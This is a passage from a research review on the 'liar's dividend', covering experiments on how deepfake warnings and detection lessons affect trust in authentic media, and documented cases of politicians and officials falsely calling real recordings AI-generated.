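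The Romney video resembles the evidence in a liar's dividend case, since it was real and surprising, and the warning led more people to dismiss it although nobody had denied it. But viewers may have taken a warning above this particular video as a hint that it was fake. That would give them a reason to raise *f*, the chance of a forgery in the odds formula, for that one recording. A news report about deepfakes read a week earlier would not. Ternovski and colleagues measured the effect within a single survey, so they could not see how quickly it fades. They also did not combine the warning with a denial, so it remains unknown whether a lying politician can persuade warned viewers more easily.

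### Videos about generative AI

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) kept the information about AI separate from the news items that people judged. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art (a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes). The control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image, and answered whether the event had ever occurred. Four items were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI.

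The odds that a participant called an item fake were 1.16 times as high after the disinformation video as in the control group (*p* = 0.019). At that ratio, someone who would otherwise call half of the items fake would call about 54% fake. The increase was similar for genuine and false items (*p* = 0.819 for the difference), and discernment hardly changed, with an average *d′* of 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 after the disinformation video. The art video had a smaller, non-significant effect, but the two videos' effects did not clearly differ. People may become a little more suspicious just from learning what AI can do.

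This is weaker evidence than the Romney experiment. The response bias, *c*, was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 in the group that watched the disinformation video, which means the second group leaned more towards answering "fake", but the differences among the three groups were not significant (*p* = 0.117).

Participants who were not already familiar with generative AI had 1.33 times the odds of calling an item fake, compared with those who were. This also suggests that knowing more about AI does not simply make people more suspicious. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as age, but using an AI tool regularly may also teach people about its limits, which a short video about its dangers does not.

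### Exposure to deepfakes

People also learn about deepfakes by seeing them. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British participants the deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. About two-thirds saw a short or a longer clip of the insult. The rest saw an educational version, the full video, which goes on to reveal the comedian Jordan Peele impersonating Obama and ends with a warning about deepfakes.

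| Version | Believed that Obama had said it | Did not know | Answered that he had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The reveal made people less uncertain about this fake but did not reduce the share who believed it. A correction aimed at one item may work better than a general caution. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which debunking a misleading article weakened its influence. An advance warning lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence.

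Vaccari and Chadwick also concluded that deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media by making people uncertain. The clips raised the share of uncertain viewers by 8.5 percentage points compared with the full video, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media 0.175 points less on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a loss of only 0.015 points, and the overall difference in trust between the groups was close to zero.

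*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports an experiment that included real recordings, whereas Vaccari and Chadwick showed people only a deepfake. Groh and colleagues gave 200 people ten speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some fake, as text, sound or video. They asked participants only what came to mind, without mentioning authenticity. Some participants saw an obvious deepfake at the start, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and the others saw it at the end.

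Seeing the obvious deepfake beforehand raised the share of real speeches that people suspected by 6.3 percentage points (*p* = 0.001) and the share of fake ones by 7.4 points (*p* = 0.057). The effect on real speeches is large, because participants overall voiced suspicion of only about 5% of the real transcripts, 6% of the real videos and 9% of the real sound recordings. This result is the best evidence that suspicion can spread to authentic items among people who have not been told to look for fakes.

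In another experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 participants 20 speeches each, of which either 4 or 16 were fake. They did not tell participants the proportion of fakes or whether their answers were right. The group that saw 16 fakes dismissed fewer of the real speeches, the opposite of what would be expected if seeing many fakes made people suspicious. Its accuracy was 7.2 points higher on real speeches and 5.8 points lower on fake ones.

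Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect such a high proportion of fakes, and so are reluctant to answer "fake" that often. Participants could not easily discover the proportion, because viewers who are fooled by a deepfake learn nothing from it about how common deepfakes are. Warnings and obvious fakes raised suspicion, while unlabelled fakes did not. People's suspicion may therefore depend more on the fakes they have heard about or noticed than on how many they have encountered.

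### Why better detection can mislead

A lesson that makes people call more items fake will help them catch more fakes, even if it hasn't taught them to tell fake from real. Tan and colleagues' participants, for example, caught 65% of synthetic consumer photographs and dismissed 36% of authentic ones. Suppose a lesson left their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) unchanged but lowered their threshold for calling a photograph fake until they caught 80%. They would then dismiss 53% of the authentic photographs. A researcher who measured only how many fakes they caught would report a 15-point gain.

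Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. This lesson would reduce accuracy from 65% to 63% if half the test images were synthetic, but raise it to 69% if two-thirds were. Groh and colleagues mention an experiment in which 94 people judged 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos. Average accuracy was 51%, and media literacy training raised it by 24 points. Someone who called every video fake would have scored 86%, so the improvement could reflect greater skill or only greater suspicion.

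*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared general advice about misinformation with detailed tips on spotting AI-generated images. The detailed tips improved discernment more than the general advice did, but both made people believe real headlines less. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) also found that tips on how to spot deepfakes improved detection.

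### Lessons about AI-generated images

The largest comparison of such lessons is *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025). They assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none, and analysed the answers of 1,112. The first lesson described common flaws in synthetic images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and the second added example images. The third turned the same examples into a game. In the fourth, participants judged five real and five synthetic images and learned after each whether they were right. The fifth explained how image generators work. Everyone then judged five real and ten synthetic images, and about 73% judged a new set two weeks later.

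| Lesson | Synthetic images detected | Real images dismissed | Detected two weeks later | Dismissed two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 63.5% | 18.3% |
| Tips in words | 68.8% | 17.0% | 68.1% | 19.0% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 19.8% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 61.5% | 17.3% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 63.6% | 15.1% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 18.6% |

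Only the two sets of tips significantly improved detection. After two weeks, people who had read them still detected about 5 points more synthetic images than people who had taken no lesson, but the difference was no longer significant.

The lessons tested by Geissler and colleagues may have increased scepticism towards real images, although the researchers concluded that they did not. The tips with example images raised dismissal of real images by 4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 9. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest change they would consider harmless, and they could not rule out a larger change for any of the lessons.

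On the averages in the table, the illustrated tips raised *d′* from 1.28 to 1.49 and lowered *c* from 0.35 to 0.09. By the signal detection formulas, the rise in *d′* alone would have produced only about 4 points of the 13-point gain in detection. Most of the rest came from people's greater readiness to answer "fake". They had initially leaned towards "real", so the shift made them more balanced in a test where most images were synthetic.

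Outside the laboratory, the benefit depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that ten in every thousand images are synthetic and that the lesson has the same effects as in the table. A person judging all thousand would catch about one more fake and wrongly dismiss about 40 more real images. The lesson would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 24% of the images were synthetic. Believing a fake may do more harm than doubting a real picture, and people do not judge every image they see, but the calculation shows that when fakes are rare, a small rise in suspicion can cause more mistakes than a large rise in detection prevents.

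### Including real images and feedback

People may become less suspicious of authentic images if their training includes some. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested 237 people before training and after each of two sessions. One group studied only flaws in synthetic faces. A second saw real faces alongside synthetic faces that could be made from them, and a third did both.

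Across the groups, detection of synthetic faces rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after the first session, while dismissal of real faces rose from 36.0% to 40.8%. Discernment, the difference between these two rates, nearly doubled from 16 to 30.5 points. The second session did not help. Dismissal rose from 40.9% to 46.0% among people who had studied only flaws, compared with about 1 point in the two groups that had seen real faces. Chen and colleagues think that people who had seen no real examples learned to treat every face as synthetic. However, the difference between the groups was only a trend, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

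In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute class with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The real images had flaws with ordinary causes, such as compression, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. They report that accuracy rose by 9 points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, which would make this a rare example of training that mainly helps people recognize authentic material.

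But those two figures do not measure the effect of the class. One group of analysts judged image set A before the class and set B afterwards, and the other group did the reverse. The 14.2 points is the second group's improvement on real images minus the first group's. If the class helped both groups equally, that number reflects only the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Averaging the two groups' improvements cancels out that difference and gives the effect of the class. By the paper's estimates, the first group became about 4 points worse at recognizing real images and the second about 10 points better, an average gain of 3 points. The average gain on synthetic images was about 8 points.

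In the paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the groups, the analysts' *d′* rose by 0.36 (*p* = 0.003), and *c* moved slightly, but not significantly, towards "AI". So the class probably improved discernment without making the analysts reject more real images. Kamali and colleagues tested them straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

Feedback alone has helped little. Ten rounds of feedback had no benefit in Geissler and colleagues' experiment. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, 501 people learned the right answer after each of 32 speeches, and their accuracy rose by 0.12 points per speech, or about 4 points by the end. Feedback may still be useful for limiting suspicion of real content. Chen and colleagues note that Nightingale and Farid, who combined a lesson on flaws with feedback after every face in an earlier experiment, did not report increased bias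 against real faces.

Lessons about flaws also go out of date. Chen and colleagues' training used faces from a generator that left visible flaws. Across the experiment, participants detected 78.3% of that generator's faces, compared with 50.5% of faces from another generator that left few flaws. The analysts' class used images from before 2025. Someone who learned to look for merged fingers may find none in a newer synthetic image, but still remember that any picture could be fake.

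### Whether the added suspicion is selective

None of these experiments tested whether warnings and lessons make people more suspicious of all content or mainly of content that conflicts with their politics. Ternovski and colleagues planned to look for motivated reasoning in the Romney experiment, but by the time they ran it, Romney had become polarizing among Republicans, who no longer had an obvious reason to defend him. Tulin and colleagues compared genuine news with false news but did not examine whether participants judged welcome and unwelcome news differently. Manghi found that politics predicted more mistakes once AI verdicts appeared, which may reflect selective suspicion, but the news items had also changed.

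Even an impartial response to a warning could look partisan. In the bribe video example, the same rise in *f* led the senator's supporter to dismiss the video but hardly affected his opponent. To detect partisan bias, researchers would therefore have to show that a warning reduced people's odds, not just their belief, by a larger factor when the recording was unwelcome.

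## Politicians and officials who called real recordings fake

Politicians were calling authentic recordings fake before convincing deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues give two examples from 2017. After photographs showed Spanish police using violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had "seen fake photos that date back to 2012" and advised patience. In the United States, Mayor Jim Fouts dismissed audio of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes" and said his opponents had released them to spoil a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day. Schiff and colleagues use Dastis's remark to illustrate informational uncertainty and Fouts's to illustrate oppositional rallying. They also list a dozen countries, from Brazil to Myanmar, where politicians have adopted Trump's complaint of "fake news".

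None of this required AI. Such claims can also be partly true. Some old photographs may well have been circulating under false captions, in which case Dastis was telling the truth about those while still casting doubt on the authentic ones.

A case counts here as a false denial if an interested party called a particular recording or picture fake or AI-generated, and evidence independent of that party shows that it is authentic. The interested party can be the person shown, an ally or an opponent. Several well-known examples do not qualify, either because nobody ever settled whether the recording was real or because the politician never said which recording he meant.

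### Denials that the denier's own side contradicted

On 25 May 2025 an Associated Press camera filmed the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in the doorway of his plane in Hanoi as his wife, Brigitte, pushed him in the face. When reporters asked about the clip, a senior adviser suggested that AI might have generated it, according to a French journalist who spoke to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ for *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?* Nobody had formally checked the video at that point. eNCA's *'Just joking'* reports a stronger response, in which Macron's office denied that the images were authentic.

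The AP then published its footage in full, which ruled out AI. Michigan Public's *A video of the French president's wife shoving him went viral* (2025) reports that the Élysée Palace, the president's office, confirmed the next day that the video was real. Macron said that he and his wife had been squabbling and joking. He also changed the defence, saying that this video and two other recent ones were "completely authentic" but that Russians and French extremists had attached false meanings to them. That fits at least one of the others, which showed him removing a tissue from a table on a train to Kyiv. Hostile accounts had claimed that the tissue was a bag of cocaine.

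The cocaine story may explain why the adviser thought of AI. A president whose enemies spread false stories has some reason to raise *f*, the chance of a forgery in the odds formula, although these enemies had used real footage and lied about what it showed. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told RTÉ she did not know whether the palace was covering something up or had simply assumed that Brigitte Macron would never behave like that. If the palace had assumed this, its denial was a mistake rather than a lie. The denial lasted about a day, and Macron remained president.

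Trump told reporters that a September 2025 video of a bag being thrown from a White House window was "probably AI-generated", although the press office had already attributed the bag to a contractor. He argued that the windows do not open, but this is hard to reconcile with the video, which shows somebody in white trousers putting a foot out onto the windowsill, as Bennett reported in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (2025).

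Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the video for ABC News and saw no sign of AI. Inal, Looft and colleagues (2025) describe his checks in *Trump calls video of bag thrown out of White House fake*. The shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent, and the flags moved naturally. His team found no *watermark*, a hidden signal that some AI generators add to their output and that software can detect. The video was also longer than the eight to ten seconds that generators typically produced at the time, though a forger could have joined several clips.

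Some of these clues are weak. Only some generators add watermarks, so a missing one proves little, and a clip's length will stop being useful evidence once generators can make longer clips. The press office's statement is better evidence, since the White House had no obvious reason to invent a contractor. The episode had no visible consequences for Trump, but anyone who takes his joke about blaming AI seriously should give less weight to his next denial.

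On the same day, Trump announced that US forces had killed 11 people in a strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and he posted a video of the attack. Venezuela's communication minister, Freddy Ñáñez, responded on X that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had given Trump an AI video as "proof". Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that Ñáñez supported this claim with what appears to be a reply from Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the reply, the video was very likely AI-generated because the explosion looked like a cartoon and the water looked stylized. In the text of the post published by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Ñáñez calls the matter "thus proven" just before the chatbot's reply, which includes a caveat that the tools used cannot be identified with certainty.

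Reuters checked the video with manipulation-detection software and found no evidence of tampering, but called this an initial check, according to a script in Atlas News' *X006-VENEZUELA ATAQUE LANCHA ESTADOS UNIDOS* (2025). People in Venezuela provided stronger evidence. Relatives and neighbours in San Juan de Unare, the fishing village the boat had left from, named the dead on social media and so refuted their government, according to an article in the newspaper El Nacional archived by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in conflicts.

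Another Venezuelan minister soon argued as though the video were real. On 3 September the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, showed pictures of the destroyed boat on his television programme and called the strike an "illegal massacre". Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025) quotes him as saying that the video was "actually evidence against" the Americans, although he could see only five people in it. An official who calls a recording fake may discredit evidence that he later needs. If AI had made this video, as Ñáñez claimed, Venezuela had lost its best evidence that the United States had killed anybody.

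### Denials that outsiders had to check

Trump's best-known claim of this kind was about the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, held the rally at an airport near Detroit on 7 August 2024, and a member of her campaign staff photographed the crowd around her plane. Four days later Trump wrote on his social media platform, "There was nobody at the plane, and she 'A.I.'d' it". He added that the people in the picture "DIDN'T EXIST".

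In *Donald Trump is wrong* (2024), a fact-check for the website PolitiFact, Czopek found that the claim was false. Local newspapers and a television station had reported thousands of people at the rally, and dozens of photographs and videos by news agencies and others showed the same scene. Farid analysed the disputed photograph with two computer models trained to recognize AI images, and neither detected evidence of generation or manipulation. He thought that somebody had adjusted the photograph's brightness and contrast and perhaps sharpened it, and that the lighting in the hangar had caused the odd halos around people's heads.

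The other photographs are more convincing evidence than the software. Rini's argument about the two videos of Corey Lewandowski applies here too, since it would have been hard to forge so many views of one event from so many separate photographers. A viewer who had seen only the campaign's picture would have had much less evidence that it was real.

Blogs with links to Italy and India questioned the rally pictures on 8 and 9 August, before Trump did. On 10 August users of X argued that reflections on the plane showed an empty runway, and a post by the conservative commentator Chuck Callesto that called the photograph fake had more than 14.4 million views two days later. Trump shared a screenshot of Callesto's post. In the experiments on denial, a politician makes a claim and the public reacts to it, but here members of the public made the claim first and a politician adopted it. Trump's election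 win in November is not evidence that the claim helped him.

A case in India involved two denials, one that may have been true and one that was almost certainly false. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) leader in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording of a man who sounded like the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. The man accused members of Thiagarajan's party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated" and "machine-generated". Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports that he also warned people never to trust audio without a known source, and cited AI-generated songs in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd.

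Annamalai then released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the speaker criticized Thiagarajan's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan, who had begun with informational uncertainty, moved on to oppositional rallying. He blamed a "blackmail gang" that he said wanted to divide his party, and accused the BJP of using advanced technology to fabricate audio.

Rest of World gave both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts organized by the human rights group Witness, which arranged three independent analyses. All three teams judged the second clip authentic, but they did not agree about the first:

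| Team | First clip (26 seconds, noisy) | Second clip (56 seconds, clear) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then less well, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

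The Naples researchers compared the clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches. DeepMedia argued that no speech generator then available could easily have imitated his southern Indian accent so well, and Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that were hard to generate. These were good reasons in 2023, but the same tests would show less about a recording released today because they depend on voice generators making detectable mistakes.

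If Thiagarajan was right that the first clip was forged, his denial of the second would have sounded more believable than it deserved to, because a real victim of one forgery can plausibly dismiss a later authentic recording as another. He was no longer finance minister when Rest of World published its findings, and Aiyanna also calls him a former minister in a later article for the fact-checking organization Logically Facts, but neither article says that he lost the post because of the recordings.

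Fact-checkers had less evidence to examine in a Nigerian case. Early in 2026, a TikTok video showed Senator Adams Oshiomhole, 73, a former chairman of the ruling party, massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. He was already facing criticism for saying on television that food was becoming too cheap. His media aide said the video was AI-generated and intended to damage the senator's reputation.

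Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated*, a Nigerian fact-check, found that the light fell consistently on moving objects and that fingers and reflections kept their shape. One detection tool found hardly any sign of a replaced face, a second could not process the video, and a third was inconclusive. Dubawa's multimedia staff thought somebody had filmed the scene with a camera hidden in a button or a pair of glasses. Leshaan Da Gama, the South African influencer who had posted the video, wrote on Instagram, "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator".

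Dubawa rated the denial false in its headline but concluded only that the video was "likely real". This is the weakest of the settled cases. Da Gama's statement carries some weight because it came from the account where the video first appeared, but she did not answer Dubawa's questions. The comments under the aide's announcement divided roughly as the odds formula would predict. One supporter blamed "opposition elements", while a critic wrote in Nigerian slang that the senator's office would get tired of explaining. Few people seem to have read the announcement there, as it drew 11 comments in its first 12 hours. When Dubawa looked into the 18 reshares, it found that the aide himself had been posting the statement on various Facebook pages.

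### A politician who later admitted lying

Mark Robinson's denial concerned written posts, not a recording, but he is the only politician here who later admitted that he had lied. In September 2024, while he was the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, CNN reported that he had written inflammatory comments on a pornography website about ten years earlier, including support for bringing back slavery. CNN linked the author's username, "minisoldr", to Robinson through biographical details and a shared email address.

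Robinson told CNN, "These are not our words", and sued the network for $50 million. In court he argued that an unknown person had collected facts about him from across the internet, used them to create fake posts and backdated them. Such a forgery would not have required AI. CNN's lawyers called his argument a "fanciful theory", according to Carolina Journal's *Robinson drops defamation lawsuit against CNN, former porn store clerk*.

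Much of Robinson's campaign staff left, and he lost by more than 14 points. He later dropped the lawsuit. In a 2026 podcast interview, he said he had lied because it was "the most expedient thing to do", as Steck and Kaczynski report in *Mark Robinson admits 'I lied' about CNN story*. He said he had not wanted to cost Trump the presidential election and would do the same again. He still suggested that some of the posts were not his.

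In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians who denied scandals reported in text got somewhat more support than those who stayed silent. Robinson's defeat does not contradict that, because he might have lost by more if he had said nothing. He explained that he hoped to protect other candidates by keeping the story in dispute until election day, a benefit the experiments did not measure and one that only requires a denial to remain plausible for a few weeks.

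### Claims that nobody has settled or could check

Some recordings are too poor in quality to judge. Noise prevented two of the three teams from reaching a verdict on Thiagarajan's first clip. When Trump released footage of another boat strike on 15 September 2025, Reuters ran it through an AI detection tool but could not tell whether the video had been manipulated because part of the image was blurred, according to Atlas News' *M007-EEUU TRUMP ATAQUE LANCHA DROGA*. If an official had called that video fake, neither side could have proved its case from the file alone.

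Recordings of private scenes are also hard to authenticate, because few witnesses are likely to come forward. Schiff and colleagues note that people still dispute whether sex videos said to show a Malaysian politician and João Doria, then a Brazilian governor, are deepfakes. If the videos are fake, the politicians are victims and their denials are true.

The same may be true of John Waldron, a state representative in Oklahoma. Days before an election for chair of his party, audio appeared in which he seemed to make racist remarks. "Those weren't my words", Waldron said, adding that detection software had rated the clip "95 to 99 percent synthetic", according to the opinion site Liberty Nation. A score quoted by the accused is not independent evidence, and such scores can be badly wrong. In 2026, a detector rated an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as 96.9%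 AI, according to the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*. The weakness of Waldron's defence doesn't show that the recording is real, so his case remains unsettled.

Other claims are impossible to check because the politician doesn't identify the material. On 15 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon". He made three complaints, as Cai reported in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026):

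- Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. Reuters had in fact verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appeared to attack two fuel tankers, killing at least one crew member.
- Iran had used AI to depict a successful attack on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Iranian state media had indeed claimed such an attack, but few Western outlets had repeated it. PolitiFact adds that Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both spoke of fake footage of the carrier on fire.
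- Images of 250,000 people at a rally for Iran's new supreme leader were "totally AI generated", and the rally "never took place". Reuters briefly searched for Western reports with that figure and found none, though many news organizations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after his appointment.

Trump did not say which reports or images he meant. He may have been right about the carrier and wrong about the boats, and nobody can test his claim about the rally without knowing which pictures he had seen. A claim of fakery can also put pressure on the press, even if it persuades no viewer. Trump accused Western media, without evidence, of working closely with Iran, and said publications that had spread the carrier story should face treason charges. A day earlier, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses US broadcasters, had threatened to revoke the licences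 of those that did not "correct course" in covering the war.

Macron made a similarly vague claim seven months later. After demonstrations across France on 17 October 2026 turned into riots, Trump and Netanyahu blamed immigration and Islamism. Speaking in Doha on 21 October, Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest and complained of AI-generated images of scenes that never happened (Boero, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*, 2026). *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the AP, reports that he did not identify the images or explain how anyone had established that they were false.

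Macron was right that fakes existed. Popular AI cites Le Monde's account of apparently AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther. But people had also livestreamed real looting and violence, and footage of crowds stoning police vehicles drew millions of views. Macron named no image, so he did not falsely deny any particular one. Still, a listener who did not want to believe the riots were serious could apply his remark to all the images.

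### Gabon's New Year address

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year, his government released a video of him addressing the nation. He looked stiff and unlike himself, and some of his opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising, which loyal forces put down within hours. Schiff and colleagues write that the deepfake allegation "helped to spur" the attempted coup.

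The video was probably authentic, since Bongo later appeared in public and a stroke can change how a person looks and speaks. It is harder to say how much the deepfake theory contributed. The soldiers complained that the address had increased doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, but an authentic video of a sick president could also have done that. The long silence about his health had also left people ready to suspect a trick.

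The doubt harmed Bongo, who had released the recording and was not escaping blame. This harm also follows from Chesney and Citron's argument, because people who have learned to distrust video will also distrust a leader who uses one to prove something true. People have doubted audio too. In May 2023, amid rumours that the Sudanese commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead, his account posted a recording of his voice, and social media users wondered whether AI had made it. Rest of World reports that an analysis arranged by Witness found it very likely authentic.

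### Claims of fakery in court

A politician who calls a video fake can refuse further questions, but a judge can demand an answer. In 2023 Tesla was defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash in a car with its self-driving function switched on. The evidence included statements that Elon Musk, its chief executive, had made at a conference in 2016, and a video of them had been on YouTube for years. Tesla's lawyers argued that the statements might be deepfakes because Musk's fame makes him a frequent target. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath, as Βλαχάκης recounts.

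The lawyers' reason for doubting the video applied to every video of Musk, and they offered none specific to this one. In the odds formula, fame might raise *f* somewhat for an anonymous leak, but hardly at all for a talk whose audience anybody could ask about it. The judge's order also made a false denial riskier, because claiming that a recording might be fake carries little risk, while a witness who falsely denies his own words under oath risks punishment for perjury.

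At least two people on trial for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 made a similar argument. One was Guy Reffitt, whose lawyer suggested that videos of him at the Capitol could be deepfakes. The courts convicted both defendants, but prosecutors had other evidence too, so the verdicts, like the result of Robinson's election, don't show what effect the denials had.

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a recording has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is authentic. This is a low standard, and testimony from somebody who was present can meet it. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for disputes about AI. It has two steps:

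1. The party that calls an item an AI fabrication must present enough evidence to support such a finding. Pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough.
2. If it succeeds, the party that offered the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the usual one.

Tesla's argument about Musk would have failed at the first step. The second step protects victims of actual deepfakes because, once someone had raised a serious doubt, weak evidence would not be enough to put a forger's version of events before the jury.

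In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve rather than publish it for comment. That August it published another proposal, Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a program's analysis of data. Rule 707 concerns the reliability of evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated, so it would not help a judge decide whether a video of a politician is a deepfake.

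### What a collection of cases can show

In the settled cases, politicians and officials of different parties and ideologies in several countries falsely called authentic material fake. These cases cannot show whether the tactic works. Trump won an election after making such a claim and Robinson lost one, but no one knows how many votes either denial changed. Experiments on denials are still the best evidence of their effect.

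Requiring independent evidence also distorts the collection. Fact-checkers examine claims that attract attention, and can settle only those for which evidence exists. Suppose politicians falsely deny 100 authentic recordings, and fact-checkers investigate 30 and prove 20 real. The other 80 are left off the list. Some of those denials failed so quickly that nobody wrote about them. Others may have worked, because reporters dropped the story or the only witness kept quiet. Readers can't tell from a list of exposed denials whether most of the missing ones failed or succeeded.

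Counts over time are also hard to interpret. Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, told Rest of World in 2023 that his organization was seeing more synthetic media and also "more claims of fake when not". He was well placed to notice, but he gave no figures. Reports of false denials could also rise because journalists learned the phrase "liar's dividend" and started looking for examples.

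The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's caseload, the only one with published numbers, comes closest to showing how often suspicions of fakery are correct. In the force's pilot year, about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. They investigated six high-impact cases in depth, all involving elections or human rights. Four turned out to be audio fakes, so most of the suspicions they pursued were correct. But six cases are very few, and the experts chose them for their importance, so they do not represent political recordings in general.

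The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports that people submit, is useful for finding examples and includes Rest of World's article on Thiagarajan. Neither the database nor the Witness caseload counts the authentic recordings that politicians admitted or ignored, so neither can show what proportion politicians denied.

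## How audiences and AI tools reject real footage online

Members of the public often call a real photograph or recording AI-generated before any politician does, as they did with the photograph of Kamala Harris's rally. At other times a politician makes the claim and the public rejects it. Most of the evidence comes from comments, viral posts and fact-checks, which show what people wrote during real disputes but not how many viewers agreed.

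### Comments under a denial in Sudan

In mid-2023 a recording leaked in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men made embarrassing remarks about the country's 2018 revolution and several of its political leaders. Ardol wrote on X that AI had produced the recording and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Later investigations found the recording authentic.

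Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined the most-liked comments under this post and a few others about the war in Sudan. Of 105 comments on Ardol's statement, 91.4% distrusted him and 1.9% (two comments) believed him. Mohamed assigned each distrusting comment one to three themes. The most common, at 35.2% of all themes assigned, was disbelief that AI could have made the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Some commenters wrote that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to fake, in effect arguing that *f*, the chance of a forgery in the odds formula, was low.

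Commenters also distrusted an actual deepfake, but rarely because they recognized it as fake. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Of 106 comments, 82.1% distrusted the post, yet only 10.3% of the themes in those comments concerned AI or fakery. The largest share, 37%, concerned Gould's reputation and motives. Another 16.4% came from people who believed the recording was real but disputed what Gould said about it, such as by arguing that the army had good reasons to occupy people's houses.

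These comments are weak evidence of what people believed. Nobody asked the commenters whether they thought the recordings were real, and the label "distrusting" covered both people who doubted a recording and people who objected to the caption. People who comment on a political post are probably more partisan than those who only read it. Choosing the most-liked comments adds another bias, since likes reflect what a post's most active readers enjoyed. People who believed Ardol but didn't say so would not have been counted. The comments show that the public reaction to his denial was bad, but not whether he would have done better to say nothing.

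Mohamed attributes much of the distrust to motivated reasoning. That could explain the comments, but honest prior beliefs about Ardol and Gould could explain them just as well.

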